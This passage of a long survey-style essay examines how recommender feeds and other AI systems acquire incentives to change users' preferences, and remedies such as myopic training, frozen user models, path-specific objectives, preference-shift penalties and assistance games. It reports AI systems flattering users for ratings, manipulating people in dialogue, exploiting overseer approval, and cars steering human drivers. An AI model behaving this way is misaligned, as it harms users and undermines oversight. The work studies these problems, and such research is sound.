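Shortening the horizon works best against influence that takes several steps and lowers reward at first, as long as no outer loop or long-term metric brings the later rewards back in. It does not help when the system can influence someone in a single step. A chatbot can flatter someone in one reply and get a high rating for it, and *MONA* states that the method cannot fix this. Researchers have also found that dialogue systems can learn to manipulate users within one or two turns. *MONA* recommends making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that a very powerful system could still exploit an overseer's approval, though short-sighted training leaves much less room for such exploits.

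The drawback is that the system will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee. *MONA* gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. For this reason, the paper did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, on the view that developers could still detect and correct those systems' mistakes.

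Shortening a recommender's planning horizon can also prevent ordinary teaching. Suppose the feed could show lessons on knife skills, which the user clicks with probability 0.2, and three of them would make the user interested enough in advanced recipes to click those with probability 0.9. The outrage example has the same numbers, so any horizon short enough to rule out the outrage also rules out the lessons. An overseer could approve the lessons and reject the outrage, but would have to decide which changes in the user are for the better.

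## Keeping people in the environment model but removing the incentive

Shortening the horizon stops a system from planning for anything, including a user's growing skill or trust. A more selective remedy keeps the user in the environment model and lets the system plan ahead, but changes the reward so that altering the user's tastes does not increase it. Designers can score each item with a frozen model of the user's initial tastes. They can also calculate the reward as if the user's tastes had developed without the system's influence, which is called a path-specific objective. Or they can estimate how far a recommender would shift people's preferences and penalise the shift.

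### Scoring items with a frozen model

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences. The feed's effects on the user can't alter these predictions, so no path runs from the recommendation through the user's later opinions to the reward, and the control incentive over those opinions disappears. The system can still increase the number of predicted clicks by finding items that suit the user's original tastes. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) contains an earlier version of the design.

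In the feed example, a frozen model of the original user predicts a click with probability 0.5 for a cooking item and 0.2 for an outrage item. Replacing a cooking item with an outrage item lowers the score by 0.3 at any point in the session, so the system shows ten cooking items. The platform receives 5.0 clicks, 1.9 fewer than if it had trained the system on real clicks. If the user sees three outrage items by accident and acquires the taste, a one-step planner switches to outrage, but the frozen model still gives those items 0.2, so the system trained on it keeps showing cooking.

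This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click. Suppose the platform fits its model to old sessions, some with only cooking items and others with only outrage items. In the outrage sessions, users clicked with probability 0.2 on each of the first three items and 0.9 on each of the other seven, an average of 0.69. The model then predicts 6.9 clicks for ten outrage items, which restores the original incentive. Everitt and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each item would get if the user saw it on its own, which is 0.2 for a user new to outrage items.

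*Discovering Agents* (2022), a paper on how to tell which parts of a system are agents, turns this problem into an objection to the diagrams themselves, because the diagram looks the same whichever way the designers obtained the model. To tell the two cases apart, one can ask whether the recommendations would change if people reacted differently to what they see. If outrage items never created a taste, the old sessions would show clicks at 0.2 throughout, and a recommender trained on the refitted model would show cooking instead. Its behaviour therefore depends on how its recommendations influence people, which the paper takes as a sign of goal-directed influence. A recommender scored on single posts would behave the same whether or not outrage items created a taste. The paper concludes that the graphical test is reliable only when the rules behind the other variables, such as the rule that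 computes the reward, do not depend on one another. It adds that Everitt and colleagues probably had the safer training method in mind.

### Cutting the path through delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to what they call delicate state, which is any part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and that deliberate influence can easily harm. They suggest political beliefs as an example, since people disagree about which are best and it may be wrong to write a ranking into a machine. In other cases a designer could rank the outcomes but could not enforce the ranking, because the delicate state is the system's own reward mechanism. The law may also forbid deliberate influence, as it can with the market price of an asset. They call the rest of the state robust. It includes things like bandwidth costs, for which an ordinary reward is enough.

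Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence on it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling or even being used as a mallet.

Let *a* be an action the system is considering, *ā* a default action, and *Z*(*a*) the way the delicate state would develop after *a*. An ordinary system chooses the action with the highest expected value of

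*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)),

where *U* is the total reward. With a path-specific objective, it maximises

*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)).

The action still affects the reward through every other path, but the delicate state takes the values it would have had under the default. In the diagram, this removes the arrows from the action and the robust state to later delicate states. Both sets of arrows must be removed because a feed could otherwise change people's tastes indirectly, for example by first getting them to spend more time on the site. Without these arrows, the system has no control incentive over the delicate state.

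The designer also has to decide what would have happened after the default. Farquhar and colleagues offer three baselines for this "natural" development:

| Baseline | Assumption about the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | It develops as it would under a trusted policy | The designer can simulate the whole system |
| State | It follows a set rule for how it usually changes | The designer knows its usual course |
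| Fixed state | It stays as it is | It changes little by itself |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and class the frozen preference model as a fixed-state baseline. With any baseline, the assumed values must not depend on the action being evaluated or on anything it causes, because that dependence would restore the deleted path.

Suppose an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so long that the agent earns only 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. Pushing earns nothing in itself. A standard agent pushes the person, takes the short path and earns 10. The modified agent evaluates its options as if the person will stay on the short path. Pushing would not clear the path under that assumption, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

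Farquhar and colleagues then recalculated the rewards with a penalty of 11 for barging, which gave the standard agent −1 and the modified agent 1. Their method is meant for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be, although in this example the designer could have included it from the start.

The modified agent still responds to the person's position. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short path. Its average reward was 1.43, or 0.9 after subtracting the penalty for barging. Farquhar and colleagues think this flexibility is often what designers want, but it also lets the agent benefit from its own accidents.

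The same thing happens in the feed example if the system fixes the user's taste at its present value before each choice. Only taste carries over from one item to the next, so the system chooses exactly as a one-step planner would, and shows outrage to a user who has already acquired a taste for it. If something else also carries over, such as the user's loyalty to the service, a path-specific system can give up clicks now to build that loyalty, which a one-step planner cannot do.

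### The recommendation experiment

A path-specific objective depends on something nobody can observe. To calculate it for a real user, the designer would have to know what that person would have clicked if the recommendations had affected their loyalty but not their tastes. A trial can give different people different feeds, but each feed changes both loyalty and tastes. Farquhar and colleagues explain that, beyond a single time step, no experiment can determine what the person would have clicked without further assumptions. In a simulation, a programmer can find out by rerunning the same user with different tastes. For real users, Farquhar and colleagues argue that rough estimates still remove the control incentive, as long as the estimates don't depend on the system's action. A bad estimate could still make the recommendations worse.

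A 2022 test of the method used the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, in which population-based training had made users' interests change faster. The simulation had 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and was run with 100 random seeds. The test treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, on the view that it is acceptable for a service to try to win loyal users by serving them well.

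They changed the score that the outer loop uses to decide which recommenders to copy. The new score judged each recommender's choices as if users' interests had followed one of three baselines. In the fixed-state version, interests stayed as they were at the start. In the policy version, interests changed as they would have under random recommendations. In the state version, each type of user came to like its favourite kind of article slightly more at every step.

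All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slowing it slightly more than the others. They did not meaningfully harm accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. As intended, loyalty changed about as fast as before.

But the drift did not stop. Even a recommender that chose articles at random and never learned caused some drift, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows a user the same topic more often, so it causes faster drift even when it has no incentive to.

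Farquhar and colleagues also re-tested context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment. It seemed to work at first, but only because it slowed learning. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, which increased the drift. They describe swapping as a weak form of the policy baseline. Each learner eventually returns to a copy it has influenced, so swapping weakens the control incentive without removing it. The copies also diverge, whereas a proper baseline would start from the user's current state before each decision.

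### Harm without an incentive

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, criticised the early version of the frozen model. As Farquhar and colleagues present the problem, a system with no incentive to influence people can still do so systematically if what earns reward is statistically related to what changes them. For example, the content that most interests someone with a certain view of the world may also radicalise them.

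Suppose the user in the feed example clicks outrage items with probability 0.6 from the start, and the probability still rises to 0.9 after three of them. The frozen model now scores ten outrage items at 6.0 and ten cooking items at 5.0. The system shows outrage items because they match the user's original tastes, but the user changes just as much as if the system had chosen them to raise the click probability.

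Farquhar and colleagues accept the point and limit their claim to delicate states that are also stable. They suggest that political preferences may qualify, as may a reward mechanism that engineers can isolate. One harmful example is enough to show that a state is unstable, but proving stability is much harder. Their own experiment used an unstable environment, and they suggest using path-specific systems to study such side effects.

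### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A designer who cares about side effects can measure how much a recommender changes people and penalize it for the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) argues for this approach because short-sighted systems can also cause undesirable shifts. It recommends forecasting the shifts before deployment and leaving the system able to plan. The full study, *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), tested the idea on simulated users.

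The forecasts come from logs of what earlier recommenders showed and what users picked. Logs do not contain preferences, so the researchers assume a rule that links preferences to choices. They represent a user's preferences as a list of numbers *u* and an item as a list *x*, and the product *u*·*x* is the value the user gets from the item. The probability of picking an item is proportional to its share of the items on show multiplied by

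exp(β *u*·*x*),

where a higher β means that the user follows their preferences more consistently.

A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their next preferences. The rule turns that estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the logged choices. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the program simulates what the recommender would show and what the user would pick, adds both to the history, and repeats. In tests, the network estimated preferences almost as well as a method that knew exactly how the simulated users changed. It still performed well when the assumed rule was somewhat wrong. A wrong rule also made the predicted choices less accurate, so a company could use its own data to detect the error.

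A forecast does not show whether a shift is bad. The researchers therefore name a few "safe shifts" they trust and treat any large departure from them as a warning. The simplest is no change from the user's initial preferences. Another is the "natural" shift, ideally the way preferences would develop if the user could see and process all the available content. Since nobody can observe that, they instead use the preferences that a random recommender would produce.

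The penalty depends on how much value the items a user picks would have had for someone with the safe preferences. The training objective adds up the items' value under the user's current, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights. The system still gains from shifting the user's current preferences, but it loses if the items it then shows would have appealed less to someone with the user's initial or natural preferences.

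The simulated users began with similar preferences. In two regions of the space of possible preferences, users choose more consistently, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people there. The researchers built in this incentive on purpose. They first trained recommenders directly on the simulated users, with full access to their true preferences, which they call oracle training. The totals below are averages over 1,000 simulated runs:

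| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender drove users into one region and got the most engagement, but the items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users the same way, but less far. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, while the value by initial preferences rose from −0.08 to 6.21. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, but it is about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement might not accept. The training also rewarded the quantities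 that improved, so the result shows that a system can learn to avoid the shifts its designers penalise, but not that users would be better off.

A real company could not see its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the training with the learned model in place of the simulated users. When they evaluated the result with the true preferences, the penalised long-horizon recommender did almost as well as before, scoring 5.48 for engagement and 5.61 by initial preferences. The learned model was less reliable for evaluation. Using it, the unpenalised recommender from the table scored 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08. The recommenders were still ranked correctly, but a company that approved any recommender above some fixed score could have approved this one. The researchers also warn that real preferences change for more complicated reasons, such as new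 beliefs about the world, and that capturing these could take much more data.

In the feed example, the result depends on which safe shifts the designer includes. A random feed that tosses a coin between cooking and outrage will usually create the taste for outrage itself, so comparison with it gives little protection. Ten outrage items are worth 4.9 expected clicks under the tastes the random feed would produce, and ten cooking items are worth 5.0. With all three terms, outrage scores 6.9 + 2.0 + 4.9 = 13.8 and cooking scores 15.0, so the system shows cooking. If the designer leaves out the initial preferences, outrage wins by 11.8 to 10.0.

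Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a strict limit in place of a penalty. They compare the user's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline policy. If Δ(*t*) is the distance between the two at step *t*, the system must satisfy

Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step, and Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*,

where δ limits the size of the difference at any moment and *B* limits the total. A penalty can be outweighed by enough extra engagement, but a limit cannot. Suppose the baseline for the feed is a session of cooking items, and distance is the difference in the chance of clicking an outrage item. The taste for outrage adds 0.7 to that chance, so any δ below 0.7 rules out the ten-item outrage session.

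Their paper is a formal proposal without an experiment, and it does not specify the distance measure, the limits or the baseline. Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational system, it might be the change a human tutor would bring about. They also note that no intervention is a poor baseline when a person's existing course is harmful, as in addiction.

### Honest change and welcome change

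All these designs can hinder changes that have nothing to do with manipulation. Suppose the feed also carries local politics, which the user at first clicks with probability 0.1. Then a neighbour tells the user about plans for a new road, which raises the probability to 0.9. A system with a frozen model keeps showing cooking and loses an average of 0.4 clicks per item. Kasirzadeh and Evans made the same objection to frozen models.

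Updating the model from time to time can restore the incentive. If the platform updates it after the third item and the system counts predicted clicks over all ten, three outrage items score 0.6 and the next seven score 6.3, which again totals 6.9. To avoid this, the system must count only the clicks before the next update, or plan as if no update will come. The platform can then follow changes in people that its feed didn't cause from one period to the next, although it will also follow any that its feed caused by accident.

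Path-specific objectives can also accommodate legitimate change, because they start from the user's current tastes before each decision. They give the system no reason to resist change, whereas a penalty based on initial preferences rewards keeping them constant. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* concedes that a system trained on this measure alone would actively try to keep people's preferences static. Counting natural shifts as safe reduces this effect, but the researchers expect any list of safe shifts to be incomplete, so the system will also be penalized for some harmless changes. Choosing a baseline doesn't settle whether a person's early preferences deserve this much protection, which is a question of value.

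People welcome some of the changes that a recommender causes, and Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that causal analysis cannot separate these from unwelcome ones. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recommender that helped would do that person a favour. Other people enjoy a film and wish they didn't. In the feed example, outrage items and lessons on knife skills can have identical click probabilities and change the user by the same amount. On this view, they differ in whether the user wants to have the new taste.

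Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask before showing something likely to change a person's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether they accept the description. The answers would give designers evidence about which changes users welcome, which click logs lack. But Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that a system that must respect meta-preferences could try to change them instead, and they leave open how easy that would be. Meta-preferences would then be delicate state as well, and the designer would need a baseline for how they develop.

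## Modelling people as agents with goals of their own

A recommender that asks its users which changes they would welcome treats them as more than part of its environment. Assistance games go further by making the person a second player. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what that reward depends on, and the robot has to infer it from what the human does.

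Under this design, a feed shares the user's reward, so it gains nothing from a change the user would regret, whereas a feed that maximises clicks could gain from one. The feed also starts out uncertain about what the user wants, so it can do better by learning this. The design also treats a click as something a person does for a purpose. People sometimes click, or hold back, to tell the system something, and a table of click probabilities does not represent that. An earlier model of assistance, by Fern and colleagues (2014), made the person part of the environment and the person's goal a hidden part of the state. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that treating the person as an actor instead captures the person's incentive to teach the system.

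Creators respond to a recommender too. In *Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tenneholtz (2024) give an example with two creators and eight users, five of whom prefer the first creator's work and three the second's. A creator who attracts fewer than four users in a period leaves. If the recommender always gives users their favourite, the second creator leaves and three users lose what they liked best. If it instead sends the second creator one of those five who is nearly indifferent between the two, both creators stay. A model of what creators want could predict the departure in advance, whereas a transition rule fitted to past data could predict it only after similar creators had left. Boutilier and colleagues also note that users often lack fully formed preferences and that the recommender can influence the ones they form, which is a difficulty for any approach that starts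 from people's goals.

### How an assistance game works

At the start of the game, the human learns the value of θ, a set of numbers that describes what they want. The robot knows only how probable each value is. At each step both players see the state of the world, act, and observe each other's action. Both then receive the reward

*R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ),

where *s* is the state and *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ are the two actions. The robot uses the human's actions to update its beliefs about θ. It does not adopt the human's wants as its own. Someone who makes coffee every morning gives the robot evidence that they want coffee, and the robot should conclude that it ought to bring them some, not that it wants coffee itself.

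Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies can depend on just the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ. This makes the game much easier to solve than most two-player games in which the players know different things.

A small example shows why it matters that the human is a player. A human can make two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot watches and then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, the human slightly prefers staples. If the human ignores the robot, they make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 at the start and gains 4.1 later. In the best joint strategy, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between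 about 0.45 and 0.55.

A robot that took the human's choice at face value would conclude that θ was exactly 0.5. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, similarly assumes that the person is doing the best they can for themselves with nobody watching. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions, robots learned more from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations that collected the most reward. The demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows how much good teaching could help, but not whether people teach that way.

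Two assumptions limit how well the game applies to a real feed. The best joint strategy requires the human and the robot to agree on a plan beforehand, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in reality. The game also assumes that θ never changes, so it cannot represent a user who comes to want something new because of what the robot showed them.

### Testing whether someone is acting as an agent

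Assistance games assume that people act to achieve goals. The test that *Discovering Agents* applies to recommenders can check this assumption, since an agent would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose other prices if it learned that its customers cared less about cost, whereas a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not be a different size if the pipe were wider.

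The paper illustrates the test with a mouse that can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. The mouse therefore finds the cheese with probability 0.70 if it tries to go right and 0.30 if it tries to go left. If an experimenter usually puts the cheese on the left instead, a mouse that wants cheese will start going left once it has had the chance to learn this from repeated trials.

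Whether a system passes the test depends on where one draws its boundary. A thermostat fails because it will not adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because the designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, a recommender whose policy is fixed after training usually fails, while the training process that produced it passes.

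People generally pass the test, which is easy to run on them because one can tell them what has changed. But the paper says they may be "manipulable like tools" in some contexts. Consider two users of the feed who both click outrage items about a dispute at their child's school. When they hear that the dispute is over, one stops clicking and the other continues out of habit. The first user was clicking to keep up with the dispute, but the second user's clicks no longer serve that goal. An agent model may therefore fit some of a person's behaviour but not the rest.

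MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, criticise the test for giving only a yes-or-no answer and for requiring someone to label by hand which variables describe events and which describe the rules behind them. Their alternative scores how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it acts at random. For a choice between two options, the score runs from 0 for random behaviour to 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for perfect pursuit of the goal. A mouse that heads towards the cheese 80% of the time scores only 0.19.

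By this score, the feed in the earlier example makes the user more goal-directed. The goal is to read outrage items, and each item is a choice to click or not. A user who clicks with probability 0.2 scores 0.19, because the score also counts consistent avoidance of a goal as goal-directed. After three outrage items, the probability is 0.9 and the score is 0.37. The score rises because the goal now predicts the user's clicks better. It does not measure where the goal came from or whether the user would endorse it after considering the reasons.

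### Users who steer the algorithm

Many users know that a platform learns from what they do, and change their behaviour because of it. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms and found that 32 had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. Some users organise large campaigns to do this, promoting authors they believe an algorithm suppresses. Fedorova and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that such campaigns can improve recommendations for users with minority tastes. The campaigns can also benefit the platform, because they generate extra engagement. A system that treats every click as a sign of what the user enjoys will misjudge what these users like.

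Steering one's own feed is harder for people whose behaviour does not match what they value. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user as a deliberate process that determines whether to open an item and an impulsive one that determines how long to stay. In one example, someone at work wants calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The platform earns more from the singer's songs because the user listens to them for longer. The user can refuse these songs until the platform learns that they came for calm music, but they give up some enjoyment each time.

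Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the user looks. Suppose the other users tilt the platform strongly towards the tempting content. If a tempting item is worth *r*ₜ to the user and a preferred item *r*ₚ, Shirali proves that the user will hold out only if their effective planning horizon, in interactions, is longer than

*r*ₚ / (*r*ₚ − *r*ₜ).

If calm music is worth 1 to the user and the singer's songs are worth 0.8, the user must look more than five interactions ahead to gain by rejecting the singer's songs. A less patient user does best over their shorter horizon by accepting every one, and the platform keeps playing them. The threshold rises as the two values get closer. When the singer's songs are worth 0.95, it is 20 interactions, although the user then loses only 0.05 per item by accepting them.

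A small costly signal can help, such as a button that does nothing but show the platform that the user is not interested. With a cost of *c* per use, the threshold falls to

(*r*ₚ − *k r*ₜ + *c*) / (*r*ₚ − *r*ₜ),

where *k* is the time the user spends on a preferred item divided by the time spent on a tempting one. If the singer holds the user's attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button costs 0.1, the threshold drops from 5 interactions to 3.5. The button works because it separates telling the platform something from giving up the song.

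These results are about a model and include no experiment on real users. Shirali assumes that the platform can work out users' strategies, that users know what each item is worth to them, and that their interests stay fixed throughout a session. The last assumption matters most here because a feed that makes people value the tempting content removes their motive to resist it.

*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users whose opinions can change and who watch for that change. Whenever such a user's opinion has moved too far from where it started, they become less likely to click. If the recommendations and the opinions of the user's contacts stay far enough from the user's original view, the probability of clicking falls towards zero. The feed then loses its direct influence on the user, but it still influences them through friends who keep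 reading. Clicking less limits the drift, but the user has to notice the drift first and misses content they might have enjoyed.

### Predicting people also helps to steer them

The main objection to agent models is that a system can use them against the person. Research on autonomous cars gives an example. These cars traditionally predict where other drivers will go and keep out of their way. *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) instead modelled the other driver as a planner with a reward function, inferred by inverse reinforcement learning. The car could then predict how the driver would respond to each manoeuvre and choose the manoeuvre whose predicted response best served its objective.

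The car merged in front of people to make them slow down, and blocked two lanes to move them into a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly so that the other driver would go first. Nobody had programmed these manoeuvres. In a lane-change example from a poster by Sadigh and colleagues, the car waits and merges behind the driver when it models them as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead and predicts that they will brake when it models them as someone who maximises a reward. The agent model gives the car more influence over the driver, and the car uses that influence for its own purposes, since it optimises its own reward function, according to an overview in the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2020).

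Agent models also let a system experiment on people. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (2018), a later version of the work, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues had the car act in ways that would reveal a driver's style or attentiveness, such as inching forward at an intersection. The car learned more this way than by passive observation. An assistance game rewards the same kind of probing, but in that case the robot probes to learn how to serve the person.

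People do adapt. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025), 45 people online and 10 in a driving simulator each met such a car 36 times. The car was rewarded for slowing them down. This worked at first, but by the end the online participants chose to pass the car more often and the simulator drivers got further along the road. Better driving skill is unlikely to explain the simulator result, since those drivers had practised until they reached expert scores.

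The car lost its influence because its fixed model of the driver predicted the same response to a manoeuvre every time. Sagheb and colleagues then gave robots a model that also tracks how a person's strategy changes from one encounter to the next. In two further studies, with 11 and 20 participants, these robots maintained their influence across more than 25 encounters better than robots using earlier methods. Drivers who learned to resist were protected only until the robot could predict how they learned. Sagheb and colleagues see lasting influence as useful, for instance to calm an aggressive driver, but warn that robots which influence people without regard to later effects could make driving more aggressive.

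Work on learning programs shows the same step in mathematical form. An ordinary learner in a game with several players treats the others as a static part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built a learner, LOLA, that takes account of how its opponent is about to learn. If *x* stands for the learner's own policy, *y* for its opponent's and *V* for the learner's expected return, an ordinary learner adjusts *x* to increase *V*(*x*, *y*). A LOLA learner adjusts it to increase

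*V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*),

where Δ*y* is the change the opponent will make to improve its own return. That change depends partly on *x*. The LOLA learner can therefore behave in ways that teach its opponent something the learner will profit from.

Foerster and colleagues tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect:

| Pairing | Average return per round |
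|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 each |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 for LOLA, −1.54 for the other |
| Two LOLA learners | −1.04 each |

Two ordinary learners end up defecting almost all the time. An ordinary learner does better against LOLA than against another ordinary learner, but LOLA gets more of the benefit. Two LOLA learners usually settle on tit-for-tat, in which each copies the other's last move, and so they cooperate. Shaping another player's learning can therefore leave both better off, but this depends on the game. A LOLA learner optimizes only its own return, so when one side's gain is the other's loss, it has an incentive to teach its opponent badly. In an assistance game, where both players share a reward, the same technique would amount to honest instruction, provided the robot was right about what the person wanted.

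### Personal information and persuasion

The experiments of 2025 and 2026 provide less evidence than one might expect that an AI system persuades people better when it has information about them, as it should if knowing someone makes them easier to steer. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues with 900 participants, GPT-4 with personal information raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2% compared with a human persuader who had none, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

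The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which studied about 91,000 persuasive conversations and tested the effect of giving the model information about the user. As *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises the result, persuasion depended mainly on how rich the replies were in facts, rather than on personalisation or larger models. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 percentage points of persuasion. This is a correlation across styles of argument, and its strength is uncertain (estimated at 0.76, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99).

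Other studies disagree about whether tailoring makes messages more persuasive. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile persuaded better than generic ones. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) gave 407 people an invented scenario, about which they could have no prior opinion, and varied whether the assistant tailored its answers to the user's context and whether it was warm. Either feature alone made the assistant less persuasive, but the two together made it more persuasive. Even without personalisation, the assistant was more likely than an expert to persuade people.

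Giving an AI system personal information therefore does not dependably make it more persuasive, at least within a single study session, and a system can be quite persuasive with arguments that would work on anyone. This weakens the objection more for chatbots than for feeds, because a feed observes the same person for months and can experiment on them. That is closer to the repeated encounters with the car than to one conversation with a chatbot that has read a profile.

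### The feed example with an agent model

Suppose the designers of the feed replace its table of click probabilities with a model of the user's goals. In the model, the user wants to cook better, and seeing three outrage items will make them also want to keep up with whatever angered them. The model predicts the same clicks as before, so if clicks are still the reward, the system still shows outrage.

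The designers could instead keep the model and have the system serve the goals the user had at the start. If the original click probabilities measure how well each item serves those goals, the system shows cooking, with the same scores as under a frozen model of the user's taste, which does not represent goals at all:

| Model of the user | What the system maximises | Cooking | Outrage | Choice |
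|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click probabilities | Clicks | 5.0 | 6.9 | Outrage |
| Goals | Clicks | 5.0 | 6.9 | Outrage |
| Original click probabilities, frozen | Predicted clicks | 5.0 | 2.0 | Cooking |
| Goals | Service to the original goals | 5.0 | 2.0 | Cooking |

In every row, the objective determines the choice. The last row assumes that the system knows the user's original goals, but in an assistance game it has to infer them from the user's behaviour.

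That inference can go wrong if the system assumes, as the standard game does, that goals never change. Suppose the system thinks the user is equally likely to like outrage items, and click them with probability 0.9, or to dislike them, and click them with probability 0.2. It tries three outrage items and the user ignores them all. Each ignored item divides the odds that the user likes outrage by 8, so they fall to 1 to 512. But by now, seeing these items has given the user a taste for them. If the system happens to try four more and the user clicks each one, every click multiplies the odds by 4.5. The system now puts the probability that the user liked outrage all along at 0.44, and the probability of a click on the next outrage item at 0.51. That is just above the 0.5 for cooking, so it switches to outrage without recognising that it caused the user's taste for it.

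Here the system changes the user's taste by accident. The designers could also give it an incentive to do so, by scoring each session by the goals it infers at the end. Suppose a user ignores three outrage items and then clicks seven. The system concludes with 99% probability that this person always liked outrage, and the ten items score 8.9 in retrospect, even though they brought only seven clicks. Training on such scores would reward the system for creating the taste. To avoid this, the system needs to know how its recommendations change what people want, which is part of the environment dynamics that the agent model was supposed to replace.

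An agent model is most useful when circumstances change, such as when the dispute at the child's school ends. If the chance of a click on outrage then drops back to 0.2, a system that relies on past clicks loses 0.3 expected clicks on each outrage item it shows until it updates its estimate. A system that models the user's goal can go back to showing cooking items at once. But if it maximises clicks, it can also use that model to look for a new dispute to interest the user in.

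## Treating people as able to respond to reasons

A feed that accurately models its user's goals can still create a taste for outrage, and its scores can't be used to tell this apart from teaching the user to cook. Some philosophers distinguish the two by how the change comes about. They think it is acceptable for a system to change what someone wants or believes, even profoundly, by offering reasons that the person can weigh for themselves.

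### Two attitudes to a person

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson contrasted two attitudes towards other people. Someone who takes the participant attitude is involved with the other person, and so is open to resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and anger. Someone who takes the objective attitude sees the other person as a subject for treatment, to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". The objective attitude can include pity and even some kinds of love. But Strawson thought that someone who takes it wholly can only pretend to reason with the other person, even though they can still talk or negotiate.

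Some excuses, such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", explain why an injury does not merit resentment but still treat the person as an ordinary participant. Others, such as "He's only a child" and "That's purely compulsive behaviour", suggest that resentment is out of place with this person altogether.

People can also take the objective attitude towards normal adults, to work out a policy, to escape the strain of a relationship or out of curiosity. Strawson thought that nobody can keep this up for long, but a recommender has no such limit. If its designers represent users only as click probabilities, it always treats every user in a way that people reserve for special cases.

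Accurate prediction does not make this treatment appropriate. Strawson, writing mainly about determinism, argued that people adopt the objective attitude because they have given up ordinary relations with someone, who may for example be living in a fantasy, and not because they believe that prior causes determine that person's behaviour. Similarly, an accurate transition rule does not show that a user is unable to follow an argument, since the rule would also predict the effect of a good argument.

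### Why having goals is not enough
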